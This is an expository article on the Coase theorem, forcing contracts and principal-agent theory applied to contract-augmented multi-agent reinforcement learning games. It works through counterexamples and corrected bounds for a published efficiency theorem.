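The idea that self-interested parties will bargain their way to an efficient outcome goes back to *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960). In one of its examples, a farmer can grow a crop worth $12 at a cost of $10, but a neighboring cattle-raiser's herd would destroy $3 worth of it. If the cattle-raiser has to pay for the damage, planting earns the farmer $2 and costs the cattle-raiser $3. Both therefore gain if the cattle-raiser pays the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the land unplanted.

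If the cattle-raiser doesn't have to pay for damage, the farmer can harvest only $9 worth of crops for the same $10 and has no reason to plant. The land stays empty under either rule, which is efficient because planting would cost the two of them more than it brings in. The law affects only whether the farmer receives a payment. Coase concluded more generally that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will maximise the value of production whatever the legal position. He did not call this a theorem. According to FindLaw, the economist George Stigler first formally stated the "Coase theorem" in 1966.

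Rejection values in the augmented game correspond to the legal position in Coase's argument. Changing what the agents would earn without a contract changes who pays whom, but the theorem still predicts optimal play. Coase did not specify a bargaining procedure and wrote that the payment would depend on the "shrewdness" of the two parties. Theorem 3.1 requires a definite procedure, and when one agent makes a single offer, the rejection values determine the payment.

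Coase also stressed that people who bargain in practice have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it, and that the costs of doing so are often high enough to prevent a deal. The basic augmented game has none of these costs.

### Forcing contracts and one-sided offers

For the rest of the argument, Christoffersen and colleagues draw on the economics of employment, where a "principal" such as an employer hires an "agent" such as a worker. They cite Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), which explains that a principal who can observe everything the agent does can achieve the best possible result with a "forcing contract that penalizes dysfunctional behavior". Holmstrom added that complete observation is usually impossible or too expensive, and most of his paper is about what to do without it.

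Contracts can work much less well when actions can't be observed. In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairer's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. If the employer can observe effort, the best contract has the repairer put in an effort of 1. If the employer sees only how long the machine runs, the best contract gets an effort of ½. The repairer dislikes risk, and pay that depends on running time exposes the repairer to bad luck, so an incentive strong enough to get an effort of 1 would cost the employer too much. Theorem 3.1 avoids this problem by assuming that contracts can refer to actions directly.

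*Simple Contracts under Observable and Hidden Actions* (Chen, Chen and Rietzke, 2019) extends the idea to jobs in which the principal can observe only some actions. It shows that if a suitable punishment exists, the principal loses nothing by using a simple forcing contract, which prescribes the observable actions and makes pay depend on results.

A forcing contract is useful in a proof because it works for any prescribed policy, but it is rarely the only contract that works. Rasmusen (2005), in *Moral Hazard*, compares three contracts for a worker whose effort the employer can see. The first pays a wage only for exactly the right effort, the second pays it for at least that much, and the third raises pay steadily with effort. All three lead to the same effort at the same wage. Similarly, a simple reward transfer for removing waste might bring about optimal play in Cleanup, but the theorem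 doesn't guarantee it.

The one-sided offer is also standard in this literature. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Moral Hazard and Incentives Contracts* describes the usual model as one principal making a take-it-or-leave-it offer to one agent with an outside option. The outside option corresponds to the rejection value. Rasmusen explains that this leads to efficiency because whoever proposes the contract keeps all the gains from the deal and so has an incentive to maximize them.

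In one version of Rasmusen's example, an effort of $e$ produces output worth $100 \log(1+e)$, and the worker's payoff is its wage minus $e^2$. The combined payoff is highest, at about 159, when effort is about 6.59. The worker exerts this effort whether the employer or the worker proposes the contract, but the division of the payoff changes. If the employer proposes, the worker gets 3, its outside option, and the employer gets about 156. If the worker proposes, it gets all 159 and the employer gets nothing.

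That result assumes that an extra unit of money is worth the same to the worker however much the worker already has. If a richer worker needs more money to put in the same extra effort, the best level of effort can depend on how the gains are divided. In a Markov game with contracts, each agent's payoff is a sum of rewards and transfers, so a unit of reward always counts the same, and the policy that maximises welfare doesn't depend on who receives the gains.

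The order of events also matters. In what Osborne calls the holdup game, a responder chooses how hard to work before the proposer offers it a share of the results. Suppose hard work lowers the responder's payoff by 2 and produces 10, while light work lowers it by 1 and produces 2. The proposer will offer nothing in either case, because the work is already done and the responder will accept any share. Expecting this, the responder works lightly, and their combined payoff is 1 instead of 8. The basic augmented game avoids holdup because the agents negotiate before anyone acts. An agent that cleaned the river first and asked for a transfer afterwards would have little to bargain with, since the apples would already be growing.

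## Checking what the theorem needs

An augmented game built exactly as published can still have wasteful equilibria. The voting rule allows some of them, and the fines in the published proof are too small to rule out others. Both problems are easy to fix.

The protocol and proof come from *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*. The abstract of the 2024 journal version by Haupt and colleagues states the guarantee in the same words. The published proof does not include the counterexamples and corrected bounds that follow. It also uses a smaller fine than the $2nR/(1-\gamma)$ in the proof given earlier.

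### When everyone refuses

In the published protocol, agents vote on an offer simultaneously, and a single refusal blocks it. This causes no problem with one responder, whose vote always decides the outcome. It does cause a problem with a second voter, because one agent's vote makes no difference if the other refuses. The second voter could be a third agent, or the proposer itself if the software makes every agent vote.

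One example is a three-agent Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent loses 1 by cooperating, and each defector makes the other two agents lose 1 each. Defecting is always better for the individual, but each agent gets −2 if all three defect and −1 if all three cooperate. A contract that fines defectors 1.5 would raise welfare from −6 to −3.

Suppose both responders reject every offer. If one of them switched to accepting, the other's refusal would still block the contract, and the agent that switched would still get −2. Even a contract that paid each responder 1,000 on signing would fail for the same reason, so the proposer can't gain by making a better offer. No agent gains by deviating in any state, including the states that follow offers nobody makes, so universal refusal is a subgame-perfect equilibrium with welfare −6.

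Subgame perfection rules out a lone agent's empty threat to refuse, but not joint refusal, in which no agent's vote makes a difference.

Joint refusal can also change who gets the gains. The responders might reject everything except a contract with the 1.5 fine under which the proposer pays each of them 0.45 on signing. The proposer would then offer that contract, because it gets −1.9 instead of −2. Play is efficient, but the proposer is far below the ceiling of −3 − (−4) = 1, which it must reach according to the theorem's proof.

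One repair is to have the responders vote in turn, each seeing the votes before its own. If agent 2 has accepted, agent 3's vote decides between −1 and −2, so agent 3 accepts. Agent 2 can foresee this, so it accepts too. The same reasoning, starting from the last responder, works for any number of responders. Policies in the augmented game depend only on the current state, so the state has to record how many agents have accepted so far. If negotiation takes time, voting now takes $n-1$ steps instead of one.

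Economists have long used stages in this way. Moore and Repullo (1988) asked which outcomes a designer can bring about as subgame-perfect equilibria of a suitable game. They found that with at least one private good, the designer can implement almost any rule for choosing outcomes in at most three stages. In several of their mechanisms the agents move one after another, which they saw as a further advantage.

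The other repair keeps the simultaneous vote but restricts which equilibria count. Each responder must vote as if its own vote were decisive, accepting any contract that would leave it better off than its rejection value. This is a mild requirement, because accepting such a contract is never worse for the agent than refusing it, and is better whenever the others accept. Selten's *Reexamination* paper justifies it formally by keeping only equilibria that are robust to a small chance of mistakes. If there is a 1% chance that agent 3 accepts by accident, agent 2 expects to gain 0.01 by accepting, so universal refusal is no longer an equilibrium. But a learning agent may never discover that accepting is better if its partners refuse so consistently that its vote never affects its reward.

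Majority voting, which Christoffersen and colleagues leave to future work, would not solve the problem. If three responders all refuse, a majority still opposes the contract after one of them switches. A majority could also impose a contract that leaves an outvoted agent below its rejection value.

### How large a fine has to be

The published theorem allows transfers of up to $R/(1-\gamma)$, where $R$ is the largest reward per step. The proof sets the fine for each departure from the prescribed policy at this limit, because an agent can never get more than that from the game. But the gain from departing also depends on how badly the agent does by complying. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, a single departure can raise an agent's value from $-R/(1-\gamma)$ to almost $R/(1-\gamma)$, a gain of nearly twice the fine.

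The problem arises in a small game where three agents share an unpleasant duty, which one of them holds at any time. At each step the holder can keep the duty, which gives it −1 and the other two 1 each, or pass it to the next agent in line, which gives all three 0.3. Total welfare per step is 1 if the holder keeps the duty and 0.9 if it passes, so the jointly optimal policy is for whoever holds the duty to keep it forever.

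With $\gamma = 0.99$, the holder's value from keeping the duty is −100. If it passes the duty to an agent that then keeps it, the first holder gets 0.3 now and 1 per step afterwards, for a value of 99.3, which is 199.3 more than from keeping the duty. The published fine would be 100, which would leave the first holder with −0.7 after passing, still better than −100. Only a fine above 199.3 deters it from passing.

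If all rewards lie between 0 and $R$, a departure gains at most $R/(1-\gamma)$, and the published figure is right except for a possible tie. A designer should therefore calculate the fine from the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, not from the highest reward alone. A fixed cap of $R/(1-\gamma)$ may also be too small for signing transfers, because bringing a responder down to its rejection value can take a payment of up to $2R/(1-\gamma)$, and the proposer may collect such payments from several responders at once. It would be safest to state the guarantee for transfers that are large enough for the game at hand, without the fixed cap.

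The counterexample shows that the fine in the published proof doesn't always work, but it doesn't show that efficiency requires large transfers in every game. In the duty game, the two free agents could each pay the holder ⅔ per step, which is never more than they have just earned. Each of the three agents would then get ⅓ per step while the holder keeps the duty, but only 0.3 when the duty passes, so all three would prefer that the holder keep it.

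That last property matters where fines are impossible. Economists often assume limited liability, which *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains as the requirement that a principal's payments to an agent never be negative. A forcing contract needs negative payments. A trading program with $50 in its account can't pay a $600 fine, so the threat of one deters it no more than a threat to take the $50.

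### When fines cancel out

Raising the fine above 199.3 makes keeping the duty an equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria. Suppose the fine for passing is 220, split equally between the other two agents, and each agent expects the others to pass whenever they hold the duty. Over a round of three steps, an agent pays 220 on its own turn and receives 110 on each of the other two, so the fines almost cancel.

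| Over three steps, at γ = 0.99 | Fines | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, then the other two pass | −3.29 | 0.89 | −2.40 |
| Keep the duty throughout | 0 | −2.97 | −2.97 |

The agent does better by passing, and so do the other two on their turns. All three therefore pass forever, an equilibrium with a welfare of 90 instead of 100. The same signed contract also has an efficient equilibrium. If the agents expect one another to keep the duty, they keep it, because passing would then lose an agent 220 and gain it only 199.3.

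The published proof covers only departures by one agent at a time. This is enough to show that compliance is an equilibrium, but it doesn't address cases in which several agents depart and their fines offset one another. In a monograph on incentives for groups of agents, Glover describes a similar problem in the economics of employment. When the agents are risk-averse, the best contract that gives each one an incentive to do what the principal intends typically has several equilibria, and the agents may prefer to collude tacitly on a different one.

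Any fine above $2nR/(1-\gamma)$, as in the proof given earlier, solves the problem. In the duty game this threshold is 600, and by the same calculation as before, an agent that departs gains at most 2 in the current step and 594 afterwards. Departing is therefore strictly worse than complying in every state, whatever the agent expects the others to do. This rules out even occasional departures, so compliance is the only equilibrium.

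The calculation relies on the other agents sharing each fine whether or not they comply. A departure then costs an agent exactly 600, however many others depart in the same step. If only compliant agents could collect, nobody would receive the fines when all agents departed at once, and the transfers would no longer sum to zero.

A particular game may need a much smaller fine. In the duty game, the pattern in which everyone passes breaks down once the fine exceeds about 258. The contract that pays the holder ⅔ from each of the others does even better, since it gives all three agents identical payoffs and leaves keeping the duty as the only equilibrium. But finding such a contract requires some understanding of the game, whereas the large fine works even if we don't know how departures might reinforce one another.

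The bound also requires the contract to cover everyone whose actions matter. *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider* (2025) studies a case where it does not. A principal signs a public contract with one agent, who then plays a simultaneous game with an outsider. The principal wants to guarantee a unique outcome, but payments can depend only on the signing agent's action. Similarly, if an agent in Cleanup were outside the contract, no fine could make it follow the prescribed policy, and the signatories' actions might depend on what they expected it to do.

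### Offers on a grid

A coarse grid of possible payments can leave the proposer with no slightly better offer to make to a responder that refuses when indifferent.

Suppose an agent that cleans a river loses an apple worth 1 and brings its neighbour apples worth 1.5. The neighbour can offer to pay for the cleaning, but only in whole numbers. A payment of 1 leaves the cleaner indifferent, and a payment of 2 leaves the neighbour worse off than no deal. If the cleaner refuses when indifferent, the neighbour cannot gain from any offer the cleaner would accept, so the river stays dirty. This is a subgame-perfect equilibrium with welfare 0.5 below the optimum. If payments could be made in steps of 0.1, the neighbour would offer 1.1 and the cleaner would accept.

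The loss from a grid is never large if the steps are small. Let signing transfers be multiples of $\delta$, and let the contract space still include a large enough fine. The proposer can round each responder's transfer up to the next amount that leaves it strictly better off, which costs the proposer at most $\delta$ per responder. In equilibrium the proposer must do at least as well as this, and the responders get at least their rejection values. So, provided the responders vote in turn or as if each vote decided,

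$$W \ge W^* - (n-1)\,\delta.$$

With five agents and steps of 0.1, the loss from using a grid is at most 0.4 of an apple over the whole game. With steps of 10, it could be 40 apples, which might be the entire benefit of the contract. A designer can avoid this by choosing the signing transfer from a continuous range, even if the rest of the contract comes from a short menu. Making indifferent responders accept also helps, but only if the grid contains an amount that leaves them exactly indifferent or one that leaves both sides better off.

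### What the proposer has to know

To make the offer in the proof, the proposer must know a jointly optimal policy, the value of that policy to each responder, and each responder's rejection value. Equilibrium analysis assumes this knowledge.

Small errors in estimating rejection values can use up the gain from a contract. In the duty game, suppose agent 1 starts with the duty and makes the offer. Without a contract, everyone passes and each agent gets 30. Under a forcing contract, agent 1 keeps the duty and gets −100 from play, while the other two get 100 each. Agent 1 can therefore ask each of them for 70 on signing, which leaves it with 40, a gain of 10. If it underestimates their rejection values by 5 and asks for 75, they refuse, and all three go back to passing the duty around. If it overestimates by 5 and asks for 65, they sign, but agent 1 gets 30, the same as without a contract.

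A proposer that asks for too little only moves reward from itself to the responders, but one that asks for too much can prevent the deal. A proposer unsure of the rejection values can protect efficiency by leaving the responders a margin, but this may not be in its interest.

Suppose that in the two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, the responder loses either 2 or 5 when the proposer defects, with equal probability, and only the responder knows which. Its rejection value is then −2 or −5. Both agents get −1 from play under the 1.5 fine. If the proposer asks for just under 1 on signing, the responder always accepts, and the proposer ends up with almost 0. If it asks for just under 4, only a responder that would lose 5 accepts. The proposer then has an even chance of almost 3 or −2, which averages about 0.5. It therefore asks for the larger amount, and half the time the agents fail to sign a contract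 that would have benefited both. A richer set of fines would not help, because the proposer still would not know how much the responder stands to lose.

Rejection values also depend on what the agents expect of one another after a refusal. In Stag Hunt with contracts, a proposer might expect both agents to hunt hares without a deal and ask the responder to transfer nearly 2 on signing. A responder that expects both to hunt the stag without a deal, for 4 each, will refuse. If each acts on its expectation, the proposer catches a hare and gets 2, while the responder hunts the stag alone and gets nothing. Their welfare of 2 is lower than in either equilibrium. The theorem excludes this case because agents in equilibrium have correct expectations, but a designer cannot assume correct expectations from agents that have just started to learn.

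The optimal policy may be even harder to find. Five agents with eight possible actions each have 32,768 joint actions in every state, and the number grows eightfold with each additional agent. Christoffersen's thesis lists scaling the method to more agents as future work. A forcing contract also enforces the prescribed policy even if it is suboptimal. For example, the proposer could prescribe a policy with welfare of 95 when 100 is possible, and the contract would bind everyone to it if the responders still gained by signing.

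In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the principal, which designs the contracts, learns which ones to offer. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) also hides from the principal how the agents differ in skill, efficiency and preferences. Its principal, which aims for fairness as well, learned linear contracts with the same terms for every agent. These contracts equalized the agents' outcomes in a sequential social dilemma without reducing overall performance. Such a principal doesn't need each agent's exact rejection value, because it isn't trying to push every agent down to that value.

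## Choosing who proposes and who keeps the gains

In the basic augmented game, the proposer keeps everything the contract adds, and each responder ends up with only its rejection value $v_i$. Let $S$ be the proposer's gain, the difference between optimal welfare and what the agents would earn in total without a contract:

$$S = W^* - \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i.$$

In *Get It in Writing*, the conference version of their paper, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) see no problem with this division in some settings, such as when a fleet of robots has to coordinate on locations, but call it clearly unfair in others. A designer can change the division by changing the rules of negotiation. The efficiency theorem covers only one set of rules, so the designer would need to check whether the outcome is still efficient under the new ones.

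### Drawing lots and limiting payments

The simplest remedy is to choose the proposer by lot before the offer. The theorem holds whichever agent wins, so this costs no welfare. If play without a contract doesn't depend on who made the refused offer, agent $i$ gets $v_i + S$ with probability $1/n$ and $v_i$ otherwise, so it expects

$$v_i + \frac{S}{n}.$$

In the hypothetical five-agent Cleanup described earlier, the proposer got 260 and the others 10 each. With a lottery, each agent expects 60. The division is equal only on average, since four of the five agents still end up with 10 in any one game. If the same agents play many separate games, they can take turns instead. (Some experiments with language models have the agents choose a contract by vote.)

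Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the transfers that a contract can make, and warn that this may reduce welfare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it need not, because the two-sided fine of 1.5 gives both agents −1 without any signing transfers. But the proposer can easily get around a ban that covers only signing transfers by offering a contract under which the responder pays 0.9 whenever both cooperate. The limit therefore has to cover every payment that agents make while complying, but still allow large fines.

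In a less symmetric game, an upper limit on payments can prevent a deal altogether. One example is the agent that loses 1 by cleaning a river and brings its neighbour apples worth 1.5. The table shows how much each gains when the neighbour's payment is limited.

| Limit on the payment | If the cleaner proposes | If the neighbour proposes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cleaner 0.5, neighbour 0 | Cleaner 0, neighbour 0.5 |
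| 1.2 | Cleaner 0.2, neighbour 0.3 | Cleaner 0, neighbour 0.5 |
| 0.8 | No deal | No deal |

An upper limit on payments restrains a proposer that receives them, but it doesn't restrain the neighbour, who already pays as little as the cleaner will accept. Protecting the cleaner requires a minimum payment. When the neighbour proposes, a minimum of 1.25 would split the gain equally, while one above 1.5 would prevent the deal. To set either limit, the designer must know roughly what cleaning costs and what it is worth.

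### Passing the right to propose during play

The agents could also take turns proposing within a single game. Christoffersen and colleagues first consider a game in which one agent makes offers repeatedly. They prove that the theorem still holds if no other agent ever gets a turn and a signed contract stays in force until another replaces it. The proposer has the same maximum payoff at each negotiation, and an efficient contract achieves it, so the proposer gains nothing by waiting or by changing the terms later.

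They argue that efficiency can fail once a second agent also gets a turn to propose. A permanent proposer gains nothing from raising its own rejection value, because its payoff depends only on total welfare and the other agents' rejection values. But an agent that will later respond to someone else's offer can expect only its rejection value at that point, so it may act wastefully now to raise that value.

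Their example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Agent 1 keeps the right to propose for as long as it cooperates while agent 2 defects. After any other outcome, the right passes to agent 2 for good. If agent 2 refuses the first offer, both defect once, which costs agent 2 2 units of reward. It then becomes the proposer and gets 0 per step from then on, so refusing is worth −2 in total. Christoffersen and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which agent 1 offers a contract that prescribes the lopsided outcome forever. With a payment from agent 2, the agents get $-2+\varepsilon$ and $-1-\varepsilon$ per step. Agent 2 accepts if

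$$\frac{-1-\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \ge -2.$$

Welfare under this contract is −3 per step, compared with −2 under mutual cooperation. Agent 1 avoids mutual cooperation because that would end its right to propose.

The example doesn't establish that efficiency fails. The inequality simplifies to $\varepsilon \le 1 - 2\gamma$, so agent 1 can get more than −2 per step only when $\gamma$ is below ½, far from the 0.99 used in experiments. Even then, agent 1 can make a better offer. At $\gamma = 0.4$, the largest possible $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, and the contract gives agent 1 a total of −3 and agent 2 a total of −2. Suppose agent 1 instead proposes mutual cooperation for the current step, with a payment of 1 from agent 2 on signing. Agent 2 gets −2 in this step and 0 afterwards, the same total as before. Agent 1 gives up the right to propose, which the original contract protects, but gets 0 in this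 step and −2 per step afterwards, for a total of about −1.33 instead of −3.

The efficiency argument also holds when the proposer changes. Suppose the agents negotiate before play starts and again whenever a contract ends, payments can be as large as needed, and responders vote in turn. Let $L$ be the largest welfare loss at any negotiation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The current proposer can offer a contract that forces optimal play until the next negotiation, at least one step later, so the loss under this contract is at most $\gamma L$. The proposer keeps whatever remains after the responders receive their rejection values, so it won't choose any option with a larger loss. Therefore $L \le \gamma L$, and since $\gamma$ is less than 1, $L$ is zero.

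The problem that Christoffersen and colleagues describe is real when payments are limited. Suppose agent 2 will make the next offer, and agent 1 can first spend 1 on a private store of apples that is worth 3 to it if the negotiation fails. If agent 1 builds the store, agent 2 has to offer it 3 more, so agent 1 gains 2 while the group loses 1. If agent 1 can propose a contract beforehand, it can avoid this waste by offering not to build in return for a payment of up to 3. But if payments are limited to 1, agent 1 does better by building. A designer who combines rotating proposers with a limit on payments should check whether agents can gain from wasteful spending like this.

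Whether rotating the proposer changes the division of gains depends on whether the old contract survives a refusal. In the general version of the game in *Get It in Writing*, a new negotiation cancels the current contract, so a refusal leaves the agents without one. If the old contract instead survives a refusal, the first proposer can fix the division for the whole game. Play is already efficient when another agent gets to propose, and each agent can keep its payoff under the existing contract by refusing, so the new proposer has nothing to gain.

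### Simultaneous promises

Negotiation doesn't need a designated proposer. In *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) studied games in which all agents simultaneously promise payments to one another before play. The promises are binding, can depend on what everyone does, and take effect without anyone's acceptance. They found that the outcome is not always efficient, even with complete information and costless contracting.

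In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, such promises can work. If each agent promises to pay 1.5 whenever it alone defects, the two promises together have the same effect as the contract with the 1.5 fine, and neither agent can gain by promising something else. An agent could get more than −1 only by defecting while the other cooperates, which would require paying the other at least 1.

The promises fail when defecting is more tempting. Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, uses these payoffs:

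| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the agents' promises lead both to cooperate, and agent 1 gets 2. Agent 1 can instead promise to return anything agent 2 pays it, and to pay agent 2 a further 1.5 if agent 1 defects while agent 2 cooperates. Agent 1 will then defect. Agent 2 gets 0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates. Agent 1 ends up with 2.5, and welfare falls from 4 to 3.

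Agent 2 could do the same, so each agent would need at least 2.5 to have no reason to deviate from the efficient arrangement, but there are only 4 units to divide. With two agents, simultaneous promises can support an efficient outcome only if each agent gets at least what it could secure as the only one making promises. In a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation is the best outcome, this requires $T - R \le P - S$, where $S$ is the sucker's payoff. This means that an agent's gain from defecting against a cooperator must not exceed the other's loss from cooperating with a defector. The earlier payoffs just satisfy this condition, with 1 on both sides, but Yamada's violate it, with 2 on the left and 1 on the right.

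A contract in the augmented game avoids the difficulty because it can also fine the responder, if the responder consents, whereas a promise binds only the agent that makes it. With Yamada's payoffs, a lone proposer that can offer only promises gets just under 3 by defecting and paying the other agent to cooperate. If it can offer a contract, it gets 4 from mutual cooperation, because the responder would get 0 by rejecting the contract.

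According to Yamada, Jackson and Wilkie found that promises can support every efficient outcome when there are three or more agents. An agent can hand back what the others have promised it, but it can't undo the promises they have made to each other. This result is still weaker than the efficiency theorem, because it shows that efficient equilibria exist but doesn't rule out inefficient ones.

Yamada asked whether two agents could do better if payments also needed the recipient's agreement. A simple right to refuse doesn't help. In the example, agent 1 can refuse payments instead of handing them back, so the offer of 1.5 still works. The agents can reach an efficient outcome if they make their promises and acceptances conditional on one another. Each agent promises to pay 2 if it alone defects, agrees in advance to accept payments only if both make exactly this promise, and makes its own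 promise void unless both accept. If agent 1 switches to the 1.5 offer, agent 2 no longer accepts, so neither promise takes effect and both defect for a payoff of 0.

With this kind of arrangement, any number of agents can support an efficient outcome, provided that for each agent the original game has an equilibrium in which that agent does no better than in the efficient outcome. This also holds if agents can never pay out more than they earn from play, as long as every agent's final payoff is at least zero. But refusing all payments is also an equilibrium, because no single agent can revive the deal. Yamada (2005), in *Alternate contracts for side payments*, found that more of the efficient outcomes of a certain type survive when two agents take turns making offers than when they promise simultaneously.

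### Agents outside the negotiation

Every agent in the basic augmented game has a veto, so an agent can't stay out of a contract and still benefit from it. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen let agents choose whether to take part in negotiations. With two players, all the equilibria that meet their consistency requirement are efficient. With more than two players and voluntary participation, all of them are inefficient in some situations.

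For example, suppose there are three agents, and cleaning lowers an agent's own reward by 3 but adds 2 to every agent's reward, including its own. Without an agreement, no agent cleans. If all three agree to clean, each gets 6 − 3 = 3. But if one stays out, the other two still gain by agreeing to clean, for 4 − 3 = 1 each, and the agent that stayed out gets 4 without cleaning. For all three to sign, a contract would have to give each of them at least 4, or 12 in total, but it produces only 9. So one agent stays out and total welfare is 6. Under the veto rule, staying out would leave everyone with 0, so that agent would sign.

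In a large system it may be impractical for everyone to sign one contract. Watson (2024), in *Contractual Chains*, models agents that can contract only in pairs, and only with their neighbors in a network. Suppose two workers are each connected to a manager but not to each other. Careful work costs the first worker 2 and saves the second worker 5. The second worker can agree to pay the manager 4 if the first is careful, and the manager can agree to pay the first worker 3 for being careful. All three then gain 1. This works because a contract can depend on the actions of someone who hasn't signed it.

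The manager takes a risk by signing with the first worker before the second has agreed, because it might owe 3 and receive nothing. Watson treats the procedure for forming contracts as something to design, and found one that supports efficient outcomes in any game as long as the network connects everyone. Agents can form or cancel contracts in sequence under this procedure, so the manager need not be left with only one of the two contracts. The result assumes that contracts can refer to every productive action. Watson's supplement to *Contractual Chains* gives games with three or more players in which only some actions are verifiable. Suitable contracts exist in these games, but no procedure for forming them achieves efficiency.

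Software can remove the manager's risk by making all the contracts take effect together. *Smart Contracting in Network Markets* describes a protocol that makes contracts binding only if every firm approves the terms offered to it. In every equilibrium of the type considered, the firms immediately agree on efficient contracts. One application is buying adjoining plots of land. A buyer who pays for one plot first has little bargaining power over the owner of the next, but if no sale goes through without the others, the buyer never holds a plot it can't use.

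### Payments for keeping to a plan

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, study simpler promises, in which each agent promises to pay another if the recipient keeps to a prescribed strategy. A plan requires only one number for each sender-recipient pair, rather than an amount for every combination of actions.

The plan must pay each agent at least what it could gain by departing from its strategy, and no agent can promise others more than it would lose if they departed. In one example, mutual cooperation gives each agent 0.6, a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each agent promises the other 0.4 for cooperating. Defecting would gain an agent 0.4 but forfeit the 0.4 payment, so it has no reason to defect. Each agent would lose 0.6 if the other defected, so promising 0.4 is worthwhile. The payments cancel, and both end up with 0.6.

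These conditions check one decision at a time. They don't rule out an agent withdrawing its promise in the first stage and then also defecting in the second. Liu and colleagues give a game in which this always defeats the efficient outcome:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.55 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The row agent gains 0.4 by defecting against a cooperator, so the column agent has to promise it at least 0.4 to cooperate. The row agent would lose only 0.2 if the column agent defected, so it won't promise more than 0.2 in return. Mutual cooperation then gives the column agent at most 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4, but it can guarantee itself 0.5 by withdrawing its promise and defecting. No payment plan therefore makes mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium of the two-stage game. It can be an equilibrium only in a weaker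 sense, in which a separate player makes each decision, so no player can both withdraw the promise and defect.

Liu and colleagues restore the stronger guarantee with a mediator. The mediator offers each agent a package of a strategy and a payment, and an agent that accepts is bound by both. An agent can then deviate only by declining. In the example, an agent that declines can expect 0.5, because the other then defects. Both therefore accept a package that prescribes cooperation and gives them 0.6 each. In general, the mediator can make any welfare-maximising outcome of a finite game a Nash equilibrium in this way, with payments that balance.

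The construction in Liu and colleagues' proof also divides the gains fairly, giving each agent the lowest payoff the others could hold it to plus an equal share of the surplus. The formula is the same as for choosing a proposer by lot, except that this lowest payoff replaces the rejection value. But agents may have to hurt themselves to hold another agent to its lowest payoff, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the threat need not be credible, so the result is a Nash equilibrium that may not be subgame-perfect. Without a mediator, their guarantee covers games made up of separate interactions between pairs of agents. In random games of this kind, payments led two standard learning algorithms to higher welfare.

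*Paying to Do Better* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) also studies payments between learning agents. The players who deploy the agents choose what those agents will pay. In a broad class of games, players benefit from letting their agents pay others, and in many cases everyone's welfare rises. In auctions, however, the payments can lead to collusion. Suppose two bidders value an item at 10 and 8, and the winner pays the other's bid. Without payments between the bidders, the first wins at a price of 8 and gains 2. If the first pays the second 1 to bid zero, the first gains 9, the second gains 1 and the seller gets nothing. The bidders' total reward rises from 2 to 10, but the seller loses 8. That loss counts towards welfare only if the seller is one of the agents in the game.

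## Choosing what a contract can refer to

The efficiency theorem assumes the proposer can choose any transfer rule that depends on the state and on everyone's actions, up to a large bound. Agents that must learn which contracts to offer and accept need a much smaller set to choose from. A river of 20 squares, each clean or dirty, has about a million possible states. Five agents with eight actions each have 32,768 joint actions per state, so a full contract sets transfers for more than 34 billion cases, even ignoring where the agents are.

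*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) objects that contracts over joint actions require an agent to specify the contract it would enter for every joint action in every state. If writing contracts is costly, the agent also incurs that cost at each step in which it enters one. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* treats the choice of a contract space as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. A richer space contains better contracts, but agents take longer to find them.

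### Judging actions by the next state

A contract doesn't need to refer to actions if the next state shows what the agents did. Christoffersen and colleagues call this condition detectable deviations. As before, $\pi^*$ is the jointly optimal set of policies that a forcing contract prescribes. Let $N_0(s)$ be the set of states that can follow $s$ when everyone complies, and $N_i(s)$ the set that can follow when agent $i$ alone does something else:

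$$N_0(s) = \{s' : T(s' \mid s, \pi^*(s)) > 0\}$$

$$N_i(s) = \{s' : T(s' \mid s, (a_i, \pi^*_{-i}(s))) > 0 \text{ for some } a_i \ne \pi^*_i(s)\}$$

Deviations are detectable if, for every state $s$, no two of the sets $N_0(s), N_1(s), \dots, N_n(s)$ overlap. The next state then shows which agent, if any, deviated from the prescribed policy. A forcing contract can fine agent $i$ whenever the game moves from $s$ to a state in $N_i(s)$. This contract needs one list of transfers for each pair of current and next states, so in this case the efficiency theorem requires a contract space of only $|S|^2$ dimensions, where $|S|$ is the number of states.

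The one-state Prisoner's Dilemma fails the condition because the next state is the same whatever the agents do. The condition holds if the state records the last joint action. The four possible records then give 16 pairs.

However, $|S|^2$ is smaller than the number of state-action combinations only if the game has fewer states than joint actions. The river of 20 squares has about 1.1 trillion pairs of states but only 34 billion combinations of states and joint actions. Most of the state pairs can never occur, but the contract still isn't short. Its main advantage is that nobody has to record actions. If deviations are detectable, pictures of the river before and after each step are enough to enforce the contract.

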